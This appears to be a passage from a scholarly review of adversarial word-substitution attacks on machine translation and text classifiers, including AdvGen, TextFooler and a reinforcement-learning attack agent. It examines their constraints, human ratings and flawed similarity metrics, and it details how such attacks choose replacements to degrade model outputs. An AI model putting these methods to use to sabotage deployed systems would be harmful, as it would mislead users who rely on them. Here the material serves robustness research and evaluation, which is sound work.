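AdvGen chooses each replacement to fit the original sentence, so two replacements may not fit each other. In "The shop is open from Tuesday to Thursday", "Wednesday" is a likely replacement for either day, so if AdvGen selects both positions, it can produce "open from Wednesday to Wednesday". Similarly, in British English, "make a decision" can become "take a decision" or "make a choice" and stay idiomatic, but making both swaps gives "take a choice", which is odd. Wan and colleagues make this objection to word-level methods in general, since drawing each word from its own top 10 candidates can't guarantee that the words are consistent.

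Making a new candidate list after each replacement would prevent many of these clashes, but it would require running the language model again each time. Checking the finished sentence would also help. Cheng and colleagues did this when they built a noisy test set, generating 100 altered versions of each sentence and keeping the one that a language model scored best. AdvGen has no such step when it produces training sentences.

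Subwords cause a different problem. Suppose the vocabulary splits "hopeful" into "hope" and "ful", and AdvGen draws only the second piece. Replacing it with "ment" gives "hopement", which isn't a word, and replacing it with "less" gives a real word with the opposite meaning. A language model should rank "ment" low after "hope", but AdvGen takes the 10 most likely candidates however unlikely they are. English doesn't have 10 endings that make a word out of "hope", so most of the candidates would produce non-words. A similar problem occurs wherever only one word fits, such as "of" in "in spite of the rain", because AdvGen excludes the original word and has to pick a replacement that doesn't fit.

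Replacing a subword can also produce a sequence that the model would never receive in use, though a reader wouldn't see the difference in the text. If "hopeless" has its own entry in the vocabulary, for example, the model will never receive that word as "hope" followed by "less". Michel and colleagues dealt with this in their subword experiments by joining the altered pieces into text and splitting the text again. AdvGen's published algorithm only replaces the old subword with the new one, so the translation model may train on sequences that ordinary text never produces.

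Even a good synonym can fail if the original word belongs to a fixed phrase. Wan and colleagues give the example of "a cooked hot dog in a bun", which becomes "a cooked warm dog in a bun" and no longer refers to a sausage. *PAEG* therefore replaces whole phrases. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that TextFooler, a synonym attack on text classifiers, changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". Human accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's altered examples from a task about pairs of questions, and *AdvExpander* attributes most of the drop to such imperfect synonyms.

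### How errors add up

At AdvGen's Chinese-English ratio of 0.25, a source sentence of 20 subwords gets 5 replacements. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each replacement leaves the sentence acceptable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the whole sentence is acceptable is then

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so about 4 sentences in 10 would be unacceptable, although 9 replacements in 10 are fine. For a sentence of 40 subwords with 10 replacements, the probability falls to 0.35. To keep 90% of the 20-subword sentences acceptable, each replacement would need a probability of about 0.98.

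The 0.9 is invented, and real replacements aren't independent. Clashes between them would lower the result, but if the failures were concentrated in a few fragile sentences, more of the others would survive. The calculation still explains how a method can produce bad sentences even when each swap looks good on its own. AdvGen isn't unusual in changing so many words. On news stories, TextFooler changes about 9 words out of 39 on average, according to Chiang and Lee.

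### What the constraints protect

Researchers use several constraints to keep out bad replacements. Most of the evidence on how well these constraints work comes from attacks on English text classifiers, where a change of meaning matters only if it changes the correct category. A translation system has to get every word right, so a constraint that is too loose for classifiers is probably too loose for translation.

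Taking substitutes from a synonym dictionary gives only limited protection against changes of meaning, because words have several senses. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pressing for it. An attack that doesn't distinguish these senses can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, 75.4% belonged to another sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The 75.4% probably overestimates the share of bad substitutions, because the senses were identified by a program whose errors can make a good synonym look like a mismatch, and because some of WordNet's senses are so close that a synonym for one will serve for another.

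Synonym-tuned embeddings are ordinary embeddings adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which draws its candidates from such embeddings. Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among a word's 30 nearest neighbours after this adjustment. But on average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, while 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the original word.

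Requiring a minimum similarity between the two words' embeddings doesn't solve this. Chiang and Lee measured how well the similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold makes ungrammatical forms a larger share of the replacements that pass.

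Morris and colleagues found failures in TextFooler's output. A film that offered "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" looks like a confusion of senses, since one can ride a motorbike. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", with a verb where the sentence needs an adjective.

Some attacks also require a minimum whole-sentence similarity. A sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a single vector, processes the original and altered text, and the attack rejects the swap if the two vectors differ too much. Chiang and Lee tested one popular encoder by replacing 1 to 10 words per text. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even replacing words with random common ones generally left the similarity above 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at about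 0.85 or lower. Most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, as the original and altered sentences do.

Higher similarity thresholds can help. Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for words, where TextFooler had used 0.5, and at 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With all three constraints, the attack succeeded on 13.9% of one set of film reviews, compared with 85.0% for the original TextFooler. When they removed one constraint at a time, the success rate was 15.0% without the grammar checker, 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 87.1% without the word threshold. The word threshold therefore excluded most of the swaps the attack had depended on.

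One of the surviving swaps changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", as Chiang and Lee's figures would suggest. The grammar checker often misses this kind of swap. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors. Its count also needs a baseline, because people make mistakes too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) therefore separates the errors present in an altered text from those the alteration introduced.

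A part-of-speech check requires a verb to replace a verb and a noun to replace a noun. It would have stopped a verb from replacing "Pourquoi", and from replacing "grating" if it had correctly labelled "grating" as an adjective. It doesn't compare meanings, so it can let a word be replaced by its opposite, since opposites nearly always share a part of speech. It also misses differences in how words with the same part of speech combine with other words. "Ask" and "require" are both verbs, but "ask the police for help" can't become "require the police for help".

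A cap on the number of changes limits how far errors can add up, and in a long sentence it leaves readers enough context to guess at a damaged word. But it doesn't directly protect any of the three properties. A single change can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "always" becomes "never".

| Constraint | Fluent | Same meaning | Valid pair | A swap it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
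| Nearest neighbours | no | weakly | weakly | Pourquoi → interrogez |
| Language-model candidates | mostly, for one change | no | no | Monday → Tuesday |
| Synonym dictionary | no | partly | partly | recommend → urge |
| Synonym-tuned embeddings | no | partly | partly | ride → motorbike |
| Part-of-speech check | partly | no | no | ask → require |
| Sentence-similarity threshold | weakly | only if very strict | only if very strict | approved → rejected |
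| Cap on changes | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly | always → never |

The columns for meaning and validity match because none of these constraints uses the reference translation. They keep the source and reference a valid pair only to the extent that they preserve the source's meaning.

A dictionary and a language model have different weaknesses, so it is natural to combine them as constraints, but few words satisfy both. Chiang and Lee found that, for the great majority of words, BERT's top 30 predictions contain no synonym with the right sense. An attack that required such a synonym would have to leave most words unchanged, whereas AdvGen has to substitute words at a quarter of the positions.

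### The examples in the AdvGen and AdvAug papers

Cheng and colleagues' opening example changes "he" to "she", which alters the meaning of the sentence, even though it directly follows a remark about perturbations too weak to do so. They present it as a change that disrupts an ordinary Transformer and don't say that AdvGen produced it. The altered sentence is fluent, and the edit is realistic because the two Chinese pronouns sound the same, so a person typing by sound could easily pick the wrong one. The example still works as a test of the translator and is unsuitable only as a training pair with the old reference translation.

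Another example in the same paper is much better and fits the definition of an adversarial example. In a sentence about close relations between China and Russia, it replaces one Chinese word for "close" with another. The meaning stays the same and the old reference translation is still correct, but the Transformer's new translation no longer mentions China and Russia by name.

*PAEG* includes an example of AdvGen's output, which Wan and colleagues produced by running their own implementation on a Chinese sentence about domestic violence. In the source, AdvGen replaced the word for "violence" with one that they gloss as "abuse", though its usual meaning is closer to "persecution". It also replaced the verb "qingqiu" ("request") with "yaoqiu" ("demand"). The Chinese is still grammatical, but the victim now demands help from the police instead of asking for it. The decoder input was worse, since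 the victim there "may require the public security organ for help". This is a single example, and Wan and colleagues chose it to show the advantages of a rival method.

The first example in *AdvAug* is harder to judge. In the Chinese original, a plane did not hit houses "huo" (or) a hospital, which was a miracle. Cheng and colleagues replace "huo" by "ji" (and), which they call its synonym. The two words are not synonyms in general: a ticket that includes lunch or dinner is worth less than one that includes lunch and dinner. Under a negation, however, the difference can disappear. Let H stand for "the plane hit houses" and K for "the plane hit a hospital". If the original means that the plane hit neither, its logical form is

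$$\neg(H \lor K) \;\equiv\; \neg H \land \neg K$$

The altered sentence has two readings. If the negation applies to each part separately, the sentence means ¬H ∧ ¬K, as the original does. If the negation applies to the two parts together, it means ¬(H ∧ K), which rules out only that the plane hit both.

Speakers of different languages prefer different readings, which the paper doesn't discuss. The rest of the sentence favours the first reading, because missing the houses but hitting the hospital would not be a miracle, so it is reasonable to treat the two versions as equivalent here and keep the old reference. The Transformer's new translation, in which the plane "landed at home and hospital", drops the negation and is wrong on either reading. The example is therefore valid, but the explanation given for it doesn't apply to other sentences. A method that always treated "or" and "and" as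 synonyms would produce many false pairs, since most sentences contain no negation to make them equivalent.

In the conclusion of their 2019 paper on AdvGen, Cheng and colleagues say they plan to "generate more natural adversarial examples dispensing with word replacements". A year later, *AdvAug* called AdvGen's sentences unnatural, although its own method still starts from word replacements made in the same way.

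## What human ratings and similarity scores show

Individual examples don't show how often substitutions go wrong, so researchers ask people to rate the altered sentences, or compute a similarity score that they hope agrees with such ratings. Michel and colleagues did both for translation. Their criterion, that an attack should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the translation, requires measuring how much meaning survives in each.

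### Comparing the damage on the two sides

Let s be a similarity score from 0 to 1, such as chrF divided by 100. The source similarity s(x, x′) compares the original sentence with the altered one. On the target side, let m be the model's translation of x, and m′ its translation of x′. Michel and colleagues compare both with the reference y and compute the relative target decrease:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y,m)-s(y,m')}{s(y,m)}\right)$$

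If an attack lowers a translation's score from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative decrease is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Dividing by the original score makes languages easier to compare, since translations from French start with higher scores than translations from Czech. If the attack improves the translation, the decrease counts as 0.

The success of the attack is the sum of the two measurements:

$$S = s(x,x') + d$$

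S is above 1 exactly when d is larger than 1 − s(x, x′), meaning the translation has lost a larger share of its similarity than the source has. For example, if s(x, x′) is 0.80 and d is 0.25, S is 1.05.

A threshold of 1 is sensible because S stays close to 1 when the translation changes only as much as the source. If "approved" is swapped for "rejected", a perfect translator also changes one word, so both sides lose about the same share of similarity. If S is well above 1, the translation has changed more than the source edit justifies. But an attack can also expose a serious error while S stays below 1. For example, if a harmless synonym makes the translator leave out a "not", the translation loses only one short word but its meaning is reversed.

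Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and damage to the translation separately, and adding them only when a single number is necessary. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) sets a minimum for each, so heavy damage to the translation can't compensate for a ruined source sentence. It also notes that translation studies typically measure source similarity with BLEU. BLEU agreed least with human ratings among the three scores that Michel and colleagues compared.

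### How far the scores agree with people

For the human ratings, Michel and colleagues asked how similar two sentences were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | completely different, or one sentence has no meaning | counts only if it makes a sentence meaningless |
| 1 | same topic, different meaning | does not count |
| 2 | some key information differs | does not count |
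| 3 | same key information, different details | does not count |
| 4 | essentially the same | some expressions are unnatural |
| 5 | essentially the same | both sentences are well formed |

"It rained weightily all night" would probably get a 4 when compared with the original, and "The committee rejected the plan" a 1 or 2, although only the second sentence is fluent. An average of such ratings mainly measures whether the meaning is preserved, because the naturalness of the wording affects only the choice between 4 and 5.

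The French half of the study used 900 pairs of original and altered source sentences, from attacks on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The unrestricted attack, the nearest-neighbour attack and an attack that swaps letters inside words supplied 300 pairs each, split equally among sentences with one, two and three changed words. For English, raters compared 1,200 translations with their references, 900 from altered sentences and 300 from unaltered ones. Two people rated each pair, and an expert decided when they disagreed.

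Michel and colleagues then computed how strongly each automatic score correlated with the ratings. One of the scores was METEOR, which credits shared word stems and synonyms as well as exact matches.

| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | **0.586** |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | **0.497** |

A straight-line prediction from chrF would explain about 34% of the variation in the human ratings in French and 25% in English (the squared correlations). For BLEU, the figures are about 17% and 13%. chrF predicts the ratings best of the three scores compared, although its lead over METEOR in English isn't statistically significant. It may be good enough for comparing averages over thousands of similar edits, but it predicts the rating of any one sentence poorly.

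An example from Michel and colleagues shows how badly chrF can misjudge an attack. Swapping letters turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would still understand this, but the source chrF is only 54.46. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The month is missing, yet the target decrease is 0 because the reference begins with "This is". The paper lists the attack as unsuccessful.

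They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. This doesn't show that most pairs above 78 deserve such a rating, because chrF can stay high even when the meaning is reversed.

### Attacks with three substitutions

The main experiment allowed three substitutions per sentence. These are the results for the French-English Transformer with a vocabulary of whole words:

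| Allowed replacements | Source chrF | Target decrease (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 73.23 | 24.68 | 0.98 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 77.88 | 18.59 | 0.96 |
| Letter swaps | 87.02 | 21.75 | **1.09** |

When the substitutes are nearest neighbours, the source loses about 22% of its similarity and the translation about 19%, so on this measure the attack damages the source slightly more than the translation. Restricting the candidates raised source chrF by 4.65 points but reduced the damage to the translation by 6.09 points.

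Michel and colleagues ran the same attacks on LSTM and Transformer models, both word-based and subword-based, translating from French, German and Czech into English. Across these 12 combinations, the sum is 0.91 to 0.98 for nearest neighbours and 1.03 to 1.10 for letter swaps. For the unrestricted attack, it exceeds 1 only once, at 1.01. Restricting that attack to neighbours raises the sum in only two of the 12 combinations.

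One would expect a sum just below 1 if the neighbours often changed the meaning and the translator often translated the changed sentence correctly. This also makes it hard to tell why neighbour substitutions lowered the Transformer's scores more than the LSTM's in all six comparisons. Michel and colleagues take this as a sign that the Transformer is less robust, but a translator's score would also fall more if it followed its source more closely and the source changed meaning.

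The good result for letter swaps needs similar caution, because chrF scores them higher than true synonyms. For example, "rapildy" keeps all seven letters of "rapidly" and three of its six pairs of adjacent letters, whereas "quickly" keeps three letters and one pair. chrF therefore scores the misspelling higher, although only "quickly" keeps the sentence fluent.

Michel and colleagues considered this objection and checked the order with METEOR. For French sources, METEOR agrees with chrF, but for Czech and German it reverses the order, rating neighbour substitutions as closer to the original than letter swaps. They defend chrF because it correlates better with human ratings, even for neighbour substitutions alone (0.606 against 0.584 for METEOR). That difference is small, and the ratings cover only French sources, so they can't show which order is right for Czech and German.

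For letter swaps alone, the correlation between chrF and the ratings drops to 0.383, so chrF is least reliable for the attack that scores highest on it. A correlation within each attack also can't show whether a chrF of 80 corresponds to the same human rating for a misspelling as for a synonym. Average human ratings for each attack would help answer this, but the paper gives correlations instead.

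The vocabulary also helps letter swaps succeed. The attack has to produce a word outside the vocabulary, and a word-based translator replaces every such word with the same unknown-word symbol. With subwords, which preserve some of the misspelt word, the decrease for the French-English Transformer is 17.85% instead of 21.75%.

### Human studies of word substitution in classification

For attacks on text classifiers, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers original and altered passages side by side and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. They proposed an average of 4, which corresponds to "agree", as the minimum for a meaning-preserving attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

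*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the older attack, had reported from its own human study that the altered texts were similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. The level descriptions in Michel and colleagues' scale reduce this risk because they direct raters to consider what information has changed.

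The judges in Morris and colleagues' study also disagreed with each other. Ten judges rated each passage, and on average only about five chose the most common answer. An average rating of 4 can also include bad sentences, since it could come from equal numbers of 5s and 3s.

To test naturalness more directly, Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with reviews altered by TextFooler and asked judges whether each was real or computer-altered. The judges correctly identified 57.0% of the altered reviews but also labelled 18.6% of the originals as altered. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the stricter constraints, which sharply reduced the attack's success, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, and the average meaning ratings on three datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. More natural substitutions are therefore possible, but they rarely fool these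 classifiers.

A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the older attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic scores with human judgements and also found that most attacks fooled their classifiers with often unnatural language. In a much larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 participants judged texts from nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. They suspected 60.33% of the altered texts of being computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. These figures are close to those of Morris and colleagues, which makes it less likely that either result comes from an unusual group of readers.

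Five of the nine attacks represent the main sources of candidate words:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Suspected (%) | Sentiment still judged correctly (%) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | synonym-tuned embeddings | 61.5 | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 65.5 | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 63.9 | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| BAE | language model | 50.6 | 55.4 | 1.7 |
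| CLARE | language model | 55.9 | 55.4 | 1.7 |

Readers suspected text from BAE and CLARE less often than text from the other three attacks, but these two preserved meaning worst. Of the nine attacks, they are the most similar to AdvGen in how they choose replacements, and the result fits the earlier doubts about language-model candidates. However, all these attacks look for words that change a classifier's sentiment prediction, so they may distort meaning differently from an attack on translation.

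TextFooler's row shows that sentiment classification requires less of a text's meaning to be preserved than translation does. Readers judged the sentiment correctly in 85.9% of its texts, close to the 88.78% for originals, but its meaning rating was only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost" preserved.

Readers were much more likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of these, compared with 25.5% of the altered texts they found very clear, a rate only a little above that for originals.

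The survey's conclusion about grammar is less secure. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it had no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% of those in the "no" group. If so, they suspected texts with errors more often, yet the paper concludes that grammar errors don't make a text more suspicious.

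The rankings of the nine attacks also suggest that the analysis may have reversed the answers to the question about errors in texts shown on their own. BERT-Attack had the lowest reported error rate on that question and CLARE the highest, but the order flipped when participants compared each altered text with its original and looked for added errors. The question about added errors doesn't have this problem. Participants found new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7%.

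### Ratings of translation sources and recent rewrites

*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* includes human ratings of source sentences altered by four word-substitution attacks on an English-Chinese Transformer. The attacks tried to remove a chosen word's translation from the output without changing that word in the source. The raters judged 100 sentences that all four attacks had altered successfully.

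| Attack | Meaningless | Mediocre | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box TextFooler | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| Targeted Flips | 8% | 66% | 26% |
| Seq2Sick | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| TWGA, the paper's own attack | 6% | 60% | **34%** |

TWGA penalises sentences that get a low probability from two language models, one forward and one backward. The paper emphasises that 94% of TWGA's sentences were not rated meaningless, but only about a third got the top rating. It reports no ratings of the original sentences, so it isn't clear how much the attack lowered the ratings.

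Human raters can give even original texts low scores for naturalness. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they were harder to translate. Ten native German speakers with advanced English rated how likely a human would be to write each text, on a scale from 1 to 100. The originals averaged 67.10 for naturalness and the rewrites 60.01. Translation quality into German averaged 56.51 for the originals and 41.29 for the rewrites.

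Naturalness therefore fell by about 7 points and translation quality by about 15. Among the 50 rewrites, translation quality correlated only weakly with naturalness (0.20), and the correlation was not statistically significant. This suggests that awkward wording is not the main reason for the poor translations, though 50 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

These rewrites change whole sentences, which lets the model avoid the clashes between separately chosen words, but they can still change the meaning. In one example, "flog poshness to the little people" becomes "slumming it with the common folk", which replaces selling luxury with doing without it.

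*Q-FAKER* (2025), which also generates adversarial text with a language model, reports that people rated its texts slightly more natural than the originals. On a 1-to-5 scale, the averages were 4.11 against 3.93 on one dataset and 3.87 against 3.64 on another. The ratings for preserving meaning were 3.84 and 3.82. Here too, adversarial text could be at least as natural as ordinary text and still lose some of the original meaning.

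Some recent studies use language models as judges. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search systems, has a model rate fluency from 1 to 5 and tells it to ignore meaning. Zogaj and colleagues had both people and a model rate naturalness. People rated the original texts higher than the rewrites, but the model, on the full set of texts, gave the originals 81.97 out of 100 and the rewrites 87.22. They had fine-tuned the same model to write the rewrites, so it may have favoured text like its own. They advise against treating its scores as estimates of human judgement.

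Researchers also still use automatic similarity scores to evaluate word substitutions. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports scores between 0.88 and 0.92 for three attacks on a news classifier. It describes replacing "Congress" with "Senate" as subtle. The change probably doesn't affect a story's topic, but the Senate is only one chamber of Congress, so a reference translation that names Congress would be wrong for the altered sentence.

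### From ratings to training

None of these ratings measures how useful a sentence is for training. Selecting training sentences by naturalness alone would discard "It rained weightily all night", even though the original reference translation is still correct. It would also keep "The committee rejected the plan", which makes the original reference translation wrong.

Ratings of meaning come closer to testing whether an altered training pair is valid, but they don't test it directly. Michel and colleagues' raters compared French sentences with French ones and English sentences with English ones. To check the pair, a bilingual reader would have to compare the altered source with the original reference translation.

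The effect of a bad pair also depends on the rest of the training data. When Michel and colleagues trained only on sentences from their unrestricted attack, translation quality fell, but most of the drop disappeared when the original sentences contributed half of the training loss. Both runs used the same attack, so ratings of its sentences could not have predicted the difference.

Repeating the same bad substitution may also do more harm in training than varying it. If a method always replaces "or" with "and", the translation model can learn to confuse the two words. If the method picks a different unsuitable word each time, the errors may partly cancel out over many updates. A rater who sees one altered sentence at a time cannot tell which of these a method does.

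## Attack experiments that try to keep sentences fluent and faithful

Michel and colleagues' restriction to nearest neighbours kept the altered sentences closer to the originals but weakened the attack. Later studies tried to avoid this trade-off by training a program to decide which words to replace, searching more thoroughly among plausible replacements, or adding a language model to the attack's objective. Some also questioned how to recognise a successful attack, since a translation may score lower against the original reference translation only because the meaning of the source changed.

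### An agent that decides which words to replace

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains such an agent to attack a translation model. The agent goes through the source sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each token (a word or subword, depending on the model). The candidates are up to 12 of the token's nearest neighbours in the translation model's embedding space. The agent picks a candidate at random during training and takes the nearest one when it produces attacks.

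A second network, the discriminator, takes the altered source and the original reference and estimates the probability p that they still match. For each token, the agent receives a reward of 0.5p if the discriminator accepts the pair, and nothing after the discriminator rejects it. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Otherwise the agent receives a final reward at the last token, equal to 10 times the relative fall in BLEU. For a sentence of 20 tokens with p at 0.8 throughout, the per-token rewards add up to 8, while lowering the translation's BLEU from 40 to 30 adds 2.5. The agent therefore loses more reward from an early rejection than it would gain from that fall in BLEU.

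The weak point is how the discriminator's training pairs are labelled. Pairs from the ordinary training data count as matching, and pairs whose source the current agent has altered count as mismatched, even if every replacement is a perfect synonym. The discriminator therefore learns to detect the agent's edits rather than wrong translations. Training ends when its accuracy has stayed at or below 52%, close to guessing, for 15 rounds. That may mean that the agent's sentences are faithful, or only that a small network can't detect what is wrong with them. Zou and colleagues use the discriminator only in training, so nothing checks the finished sentences.

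Human ratings are therefore the better evidence. Zou and colleagues sampled 10% of the sentences and had people rate them on Michel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5, in a double-blind test that mixed the agent's sentences with those of other attacks. The main competitor was their own version of Michel and colleagues' gradient search, which needs a preset ratio of tokens to change. These are the results for two Chinese-English Transformers:

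| Model and its BLEU before the attack | Attack | BLEU after | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, 41.16 | Agent | 33.72 | **3.73** |
| | Gradient search, ratio 0.2 | 33.46 | 3.23 |
| | Gradient search, ratio 0.3 | 29.86 | 2.49 |
| Subword-based, 44.06 | Agent | 35.48 | 3.79 |
| | Gradient search, ratio 0.2 | 35.52 | **3.88** |
| | Gradient search, ratio 0.4 | 28.18 | 2.90 |

At a ratio of 0.2, gradient search and the agent do almost the same damage, so their ratings can be compared directly. The agent's rating is half a point better on the word-based model and slightly worse on the subword-based one. Its large lead at 0.4 is less informative, because gradient search at that ratio also lowers BLEU nearly twice as much as the agent does. On the five other models, the agent leads at 0.2 by 0.02 to 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. The agent has a clear advantage at equal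 damage on only one of the seven models, the only one that uses whole words.

The agent has practical advantages over gradient search. It chooses the number of changes itself, whereas someone has to tune the ratio for gradient search. The agent's average rating never fell below 3.73, and after about 30 hours of training on one graphics card, it works without reference translations or gradients. But a rating of 3.8 lies between "same key information, different details" and "essentially the same", so many of the altered sentences must differ from the originals in some detail that makes the original reference translation inaccurate.

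Ratings were also needed because the study's automatic score is easily inflated. The score is the relative fall in BLEU divided by the amount of change in the source, measured with character-level BLEU. On a recurrent English-German model, random noise scored 6.69 and the agent 2.04, although raters gave the noisy sentences 2.32 out of 5 and the agent's 3.95. The noise altered few characters, which made the divisor tiny, so Zou and colleagues exclude it from their comparison.

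The paper's best example is a Chinese sentence in which 40 million voters are to choose the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. Gradient search changed 16 to 6 and the president to a foreign minister, and the translation reflected both changes. The agent instead wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with digits in place of Chinese numerals and swapped one counting word for people with another. In the new translation, the voters elect "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". This is a real failure, because the numbers in the source have not changed. The agent also turned "the whole country" into "nationwide", which is clumsy in Chinese before a number.

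Zou and colleagues also reversed the reward to look for edits that improve translations. They found no overall gain, but some single edits helped. For example, replacing one Chinese word for "parking" with another made the model translate "in southern district", a phrase it had previously left out.

The agent replaces numbers, suffixes and the names of people, places and organisations more often than random noise does. The paper's explanation is that these are the translator's weak spots. Another explanation is that a name's nearest neighbour is often a different name, so swapping them changes the correct translation in a way that is hard to detect with the discriminator. The ratings aren't broken down by type of word, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

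The same doubt applies to the paper's transfer tests, which used agents trained against a Transformer to attack a recurrent model and vice versa. In three of six cases, the agent trained against the other kind of model did more damage than the agent trained against the model under attack. The Chinese-English subword Transformer, for example, lost 8.58 BLEU to the agent trained against it and 10.92 to the agent trained against the recurrent model. Shared weaknesses would produce this pattern, but so would changes of meaning, which lower any model's score against the original reference translation.

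### Translating the altered sentence back

In October 2020, someone reported on Google's translation forum that "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election" got the same Chinese translation, which meant that he had won. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite this case, which did not come from their own attack, in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* to show that scoring the translation of an altered sentence against the original sentence's reference translation can miss errors. The score doesn't fall because the two translations are identical, although the second means the opposite of its source.

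The comparison can also count a correct translation as a failure. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a Chinese speaker says that new technologies have promoted development in Asia, Europe and America. An attack replaces the technologies with "high-level leadership", and the translation changes to match. BLEU against the old reference falls from 39.20 to 2.86, so the attack appears very successful. Zhang and colleagues present the edit as a synonym substitution that changes the correct reference, but leadership is not a synonym for technology. The result is better described as a different sentence that the model translated correctly.

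Their remedy is to translate the altered sentence into the target language and back, then compare the result with the altered sentence itself. Let f be the attacked translator, g a backward translator, and x̂ = g(f(x)) the sentence that returns. With BLEU as the similarity s, the adversarial effect is

$$E(x,x') = s(x,\hat{x}) - s(x',\hat{x}')$$

An altered sentence counts as adversarial if E reaches a chosen threshold, the edit is small, and the original sentence was translated and reconstructed well. If "lost" is reconstructed as "won", the second similarity falls and the test registers the error. The test registers no error if the sentence about leaders is reconstructed as a sentence about leaders. A major advantage of the test is that it needs no reference translation for the altered sentence.

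To find sentences with a high E, Zhang and colleagues draw candidate replacements from each word's 10 nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words, as BERT is. A parser check is meant to preserve the grammar. The attack tries every candidate at every position, running both translators each time, and keeps the swap with the largest effect. It repeats this until it has replaced 20% of the words. A local search then restores one replaced word at a time and tries replacements elsewhere, with some random moves so that it doesn't get stuck.

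To save time, the search concentrates on the words with the highest saliency, defined as

$$S(x,w_i) = 1 - P(w_i \mid \text{the other words})$$

where the probability comes from the masked language model. In "in spite of the rain", the model might give "of" a probability of 0.99, so its saliency is 0.01. In "The meeting is on Monday", it might give "Monday" 0.15, for a saliency of 0.85. The idea is that many other words would fit in the second gap. But these are also the words that the context does least to determine, so replacing them is most likely to change what the sentence says. Since the round-trip test permits changes of meaning, nothing in the search holds this back apart from the choice of neighbours.

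The simplest version of the attack picks positions at random and then chooses the most damaging candidate for each. On one Chinese-English test set, it lowered a Transformer's round-trip score by 70.36% on average and took 0.34 minutes per sentence. Choosing the best position as well raised the drop to 95.25% and took 2.87 minutes. Adding the local search gained only one more point and took 8.23 minutes. Leaving out saliency would have gained a further 0.36 points but taken 25.47 minutes. On English-German and English-Russian models that had won a translation competition, the full attack lowered the round-trip score by just over 92%.

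The test has a flaw that inflates these figures. Suppose "It rained heavily all night" is translated into German and back and returns unchanged, for a BLEU of 100. The altered sentence "It rained weightily all night" should get the same German translation, so it returns with "heavily" in place of "weightily". The translator has made no mistake, but plain BLEU is 0 because no run of four words in the returned sentence matches the altered one, and E is as large as it can be. An attack that searches for a high E will therefore tend to find rare words that any good pair of translators replaces with common ones.

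The test can also miss real errors. If a translator translates "bank" in "He fished from the bank" as the German "Bank", which means a bench or a financial institution, the backward translator may well return "bank". The wrong translation would then get a perfect score.

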